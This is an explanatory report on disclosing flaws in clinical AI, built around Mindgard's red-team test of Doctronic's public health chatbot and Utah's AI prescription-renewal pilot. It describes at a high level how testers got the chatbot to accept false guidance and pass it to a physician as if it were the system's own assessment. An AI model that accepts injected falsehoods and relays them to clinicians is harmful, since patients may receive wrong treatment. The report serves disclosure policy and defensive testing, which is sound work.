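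CVE numbers suit AI flaws best when an attack crosses a security boundary in a named product. In 2025 Microsoft assigned one to a flaw that could make its Copilot assistant leak a user's data, and fixed the flaw on its own servers. Persuading a chatbot to give bad medical advice doesn't cross such a boundary, however easy it is. That weakness will probably get no CVE number or government advisory, and a hospital's scanning software won't check for it.

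### The Mindgard report

Doctronic, a New York company, runs a telehealth clinic in all 50 states and a public chatbot that gives health advice. Since January 2026 it has also run a pilot in Utah in which its AI handles prescription renewals. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) relaxes certain state rules for 12 months. It states that this is not an endorsement, and patients keep their right to sue the company.

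Mindgard, which sells AI testing, examined the public chatbot three days after the date of the agreement. The chatbot accepted false guidance, which then appeared in a summary meant for a physician. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* gives this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Mindgard starts testing and finds the weaknesses |
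| 23 January | Mindgard asks Doctronic's support desk how to report them. Someone at the company replies, receives the report and passes it to an internal team |
| 25 January | An automated message closes the support ticket |
| 27 January | Mindgard replies that the problem remains and that it intends to publish |
| 29 January | Another automated message closes the ticket |
| 3 March | Mindgard publishes |

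Mindgard gave the story first to Axios. Its article *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reported the researchers' claim that the flaws persisted, along with Doctronic's statement that it welcomed responsible disclosure and ran its own adversarial tests.

Neither side followed the standard process very well. A person at Doctronic read the report and forwarded it the same day, but a support desk whose software closes tickets automatically is a poor place to receive safety reports. Mindgard's opening question suggests that it had found no published security contact.

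Mindgard published its findings 39 days after first reporting them, whereas the CERT Coordination Center normally waits 45 days and Google waits 90. It had at least announced five weeks earlier that it intended to publish. It says it shared the findings with "the relevant parties", but its timeline lists only Doctronic. After the second automated message, the obvious next step was to contact a coordinator or the Utah office that oversees the pilot.

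### What the test did and did not establish

Doctronic's main reply was that Mindgard had tested a different product. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, co-chief executive Matt Pavelle says the Utah system takes the list of medicines from the patient's records, renews only what a clinician has already prescribed, checks doses against outside databases and sends unusual cases to a physician. It works from a fixed list of about 190 drugs, which excludes controlled drugs such as opioids.

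Utah's reply was similar. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. It acknowledged that a red-team report had found potential vulnerabilities, but said the pilot's safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". The office also told MedCity News that it had known about this kind of risk before the launch, and that independent red teaming was valuable.

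Mindgard's test showed that testers could mislead the public chatbot and that false information could reach a physician in a summary that looked like the system's own assessment, but it didn't show that anyone could get a wrong prescription through the Utah pilot. Mindgard says it requested no prescriptions, opened no real patients' records and did not interfere with real consultations, so it also couldn't test whether a physician would have noticed the error. When MedCity News asked Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, about Doctronic's objection, he said his firm could neither prove nor disprove that another version of the chatbot existed.

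The replies about Utah are mostly sound, but they don't address the public chatbot Mindgard tested, which is available nationwide. Pavelle told Axios that, for the chatbot, a licensed physician reviews any prescription before authorising it. This safeguard depends on the physician who receives the misleading summary, and physicians in the studies of AI-drafted messages often missed errors in the drafts. Neither Pavelle nor his co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, said in these articles whether the company had changed the chatbot.

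Some of the pilot's safeguards are much easier to trust than others. If ordinary software enforces the drug list and the ban on changing doses, as with the message assistant's refill limit, Pavelle's claim that the chatbot cannot prescribe anything outside the list is plausible and easy to check. But the AI must also judge whether a patient should stay on a listed drug, by asking about side effects, allergies and whether the treatment still works. A patient who wants to avoid an appointment can give false answers. Pavelle remarked that he knew of no large black market for statins. That is a fair point about resale, but a patient who hides a side effect to keep taking the drug may still be harmed.

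Nobody outside the project seems to have published an adversarial test of the Utah version. On its status page, the state refers to the office's own review of the safeguards but doesn't say whether anyone tried Mindgard's attacks on the pilot, which would have been the quickest way to settle the dispute.

### The state's five-month figures

In May, Utah published data on the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the remaining 9%. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

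Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cautions that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed it. It also gives a higher figure, reporting that in 97% of cases at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate. That measure is generous because the second physician looked only at cases the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the figure. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, says that clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, which is a more useful comparison.

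These figures all describe how the system performs in ordinary use, not how well it resists attack. If five patients in every 1,000 lied to get a renewal and all five succeeded, the agreement rate would fall by at most half a percentage point. It might not fall at all, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. A physician who read the same false answers would probably agree with the AI.

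The same problem can arise when everyone is honest. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) compared a patient's full health record with the dispensing record, which shows what pharmacies have supplied. A dispensing record may not show that a hospital doctor has since stopped a drug, or that the patient's kidneys have worsened. The rule that the AI can renew only existing prescriptions doesn't prevent this problem, because the outdated prescription still exists.

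The memo conceded that this missing information matters most for chronic diseases, the conditions the pilot treats. It still recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment. One reason was that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might exclude the people who would benefit most. The memo also argued that the drug list already left out the medicines for which a full record matters most, and that many ordinary renewals rely on equally little information.

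The memo proposed removing a class of heart rhythm drugs from the list and adding safety questions for patients on blood thinners. It also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The state's slides list changes to the pilot, including the removal of one drug, clearer liability terms, better access to records and outside validation of the reported data. These changes are worthwhile, but none of the listed changes tests whether the system can be deliberately manipulated.

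### The call for suspension

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and decide whether the dose is still right. Without that assessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for years. The letter does not mention Mindgard's test, so their objection would apply even if the chatbot could not be manipulated.

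The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said the pilot was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. Several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The department invited the board to review the data but also rebuked it for writing outside a public meeting.

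The advocacy group Public Citizen backed the board, as did Daniel Aaron, a law professor with a medical degree, in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). Aaron said the system met the federal definition of a medical device, but that neither federal nor state checks were protecting patients because the FDA had signalled a hands-off approach to AI and Utah had waived its own rules. He also doubted that the pilot's methods would produce reliable data. The department told KUER that the board's concerns seemed to come from "misperceptions" and that the law did not require it to consult the board.

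The state had the better argument about the immediate risk. As long as a physician authorises every renewal, the pilot is not very different from an ordinary telehealth refill service, although it would be more reassuring if the physicians didn't work for Doctronic. But the board was right about the process. The May memo's proposals on specific drugs responded to concerns that members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised in public, and the state could have had that advice before the launch.

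The company's best argument for continuing the pilot is that delay also harms patients. It cites an estimate of 125,000 preventable US deaths a year among people who don't take their medicines as prescribed. However, that figure covers every reason for missing a medicine, including cost, and the state said on its status page that it did not yet have robust evidence of the pilot's benefits.

The dispute will matter more if the pilot reaches its second phase, in which the AI's renewals go to the pharmacy before a clinician reviews them. Accounts differ on how many renewals clinicians will review in that phase. According to the state's letter, clinician review is required soon after the prescription is issued, which seems to mean every prescription. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases, in which case nine out of ten wrong renewals could go unnoticed. Patients should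 be able to find out which account is correct.

The standard for advancing also needs a clear definition. In a newer acne pilot run by Nolla Health, Holland & Knight reports, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and must not miss any case that needs immediate escalation. Neither requirement involves an attack. Under the same 95% threshold, Doctronic's system would fail on the measure that gives 91% and pass on the one that gives 97%, so the choice of measure could decide whether it advances.

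Seven months after the pilot began, Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in its first phase. By then the state had started an independent review and formed a joint working group with the board. The state does not appear to have announced a move to the second phase since. According to KPCW, August AI's pilot, announced in October, draws on lessons from Doctronic's, with closer links to health records and a new formula for deciding which drugs are too risky.

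### Who needs to know what

A single announcement rarely serves everyone affected by a weakness.

| Audience | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | The product's name, the kind of advice to distrust, whether to recheck a past answer or prescription, and where to report harm | The attack itself |
| Hospitals | Affected versions and settings, how often the attack worked, which safeguards stopped it, and what to switch off meanwhile | Attack text, unless they have staff who can test with it safely |
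| Regulators | The full report, including attack text, logs and the developer's response | Real patients' details, unless someone was harmed |
| Other developers | The class of weakness, the underlying model, and which repairs failed | The names of affected hospitals |

Patients probably learned the least from the Utah dispute. Someone who had used Doctronic's public chatbot in February would have read in March that researchers had tricked a prescription bot, and then that the bot in Utah was a different system. She still would not have known whether her own conversation was reliable. It very probably was, because the failure required someone to supply false guidance. The company could have explained this in a sentence.

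Regulators can't rely on developers to pass on outside reports unless the rules require it. Doctronic's agreement requires the company to submit monthly data and to report any user complaint or harm from a prescription renewal that it learns about. The agreement does not list weaknesses that outsiders report before anyone is hurt. The office can ask for other relevant information, but only if it knows there is something to ask about.

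### What to publish

A full report gives readers the most reason to believe a finding. Other researchers can check the grading, see whether the tester left out many good answers, and repeat the attack on newer models, as they did with the Stanford prompts. But a full report also saves time for anyone who wants to misuse the product.

A summary can omit the attack text and still give the product, version, dates, tester's level of access, number of attempts, failures, likely harm and repair status. Readers then have to trust the tester, who may have a product or service to sell. An independent expert can reduce this problem by reviewing the full evidence and confirming that the summary is fair.

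With a confidential filing, the tester or developer sends everything to a regulator and publishes nothing. Companies are likely to be more candid when their competitors and customers can't read the report, but outsiders then can't tell whether the regulator handled a weakness well or did nothing. Utah has taken a middle course by publishing the agreement, a status page and summary data while classifying Doctronic's application as a protected record. Publishing the results is particularly important in Utah because the same sandbox office grants the exemption and judges whether the product is safe enough to keep it, although the state says it has no stake in the company's success.

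A shared incident register collects events from many hospitals, which helps distinguish product faults from isolated errors. The same wrong refill at six hospitals, for example, suggests a fault in the product. NASA has run a similar confidential scheme for aviation since 1976, collecting safety reports from pilots and others, who get some protection from penalties for unintentional violations. In medicine, the FDA publishes reports of injuries and malfunctions involving devices, but no comparable public collection exists for AI products outside the device rules. A register depends on someone noticing that the AI was involved, and it usually reveals a weakness only after something has gone wrong.

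The case for withholding details depends on how much they would help an attacker. Pavelle said the manipulation Mindgard used was already well understood, and Mindgard's Aaron Portnoy told Axios that Doctronic's systems were among the easiest he had ever broken. If both are right, a determined person could quickly find a similar attack, so secrecy would do little to protect patients and would mostly spare the company embarrassment. Even so, a ready-made attack helps people who wouldn't have bothered to write one, and readers rarely need the exact words to understand the danger.

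For most clinical AI systems, the best default is probably to publish a summary on a fixed date and send the full report to the developer, the regulator, and hospitals that can handle it. The tester can release the attack text later if a fixed limit has made it harmless. If the weakness remains in the model, the tester should keep the text private for longer but still disclose that the weakness exists. A hospital that knows the message assistant accepts false doses can switch off the refill queue immediately, without knowing how to carry out the attack.

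### Legal risk and safe harbour

Mindgard used its own accounts on a public chatbot, which is about the safest way for an outsider to test. To test the Utah pilot without permission, it would have had to pass the identity checks and request a real prescription, perhaps under false pretences, which could be a crime. This legal risk helps explain why the public has evidence about the chatbot but none about the pilot system, which matters more.

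In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under it for good-faith security research. This policy was written with security flaws in mind, so a pharmacist who tries to make a chatbot recommend a dangerous dose can't be certain that the policy covers her. It also doesn't stop a company from suing. She may also break the product's terms of use, which often forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards.

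Copyright law bans people from bypassing digital locks but exempts good-faith security research. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to add an exemption for research into whether AI systems are trustworthy. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their platforms, such as the power to close accounts, rather than from the ban.

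A safe harbour would protect good-faith testers from these risks. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to commit to not taking legal action against such testers and not suspending their accounts for testing. A promise not to sue is of limited use to a researcher whose account has been suspended. Companies may reasonably worry that real attackers would claim to be researchers, so the protection should depend on conduct, such as avoiding real patients' data and reporting promptly.

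*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller system with three parts. Testers would file standard flaw reports, which record details such as the system's version, the policy its behaviour violated, who could be harmed, and how severe and common the flaw seems. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept reports of more than security flaws and include a safe harbour. A coordination centre would send each report to everyone who needs it.

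The last part would be especially useful in medicine. A tester who found that the message assistant accepted false doses could send one report, and the centre could pass it to the model's developer, other vendors that use the model, and the affected hospitals. But the centre would hold many working attacks, so it would need very good security.

Progress since then has been piecemeal and voluntary. Some AI companies pay outsiders to report particular safety failures, and each company sets its own terms. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such reward schemes, published a standard safe harbour for AI research, but it protects testers only from companies that adopt it. No US federal law appears to guarantee protection for people who test AI in good faith, and no national centre coordinates flaw reports about clinical AI. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the largest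 models to report critical safety incidents to the state. It defines these incidents in terms of catastrophes and loss of control, so a single wrong refill would not normally count.

Utah could fix much of this for its own pilots without waiting for Congress, because it already sets the conditions for companies that take part. It could require each company to supply a test copy of its system with fictitious patients, name a person who receives safety reports, forward those reports to the state within a few days, and promise not to sue or lock out testers who follow published rules. Doctronic's 12-month agreement expires in early January 2027 unless the state renews it, and renewal would be a convenient time to add these requirements.
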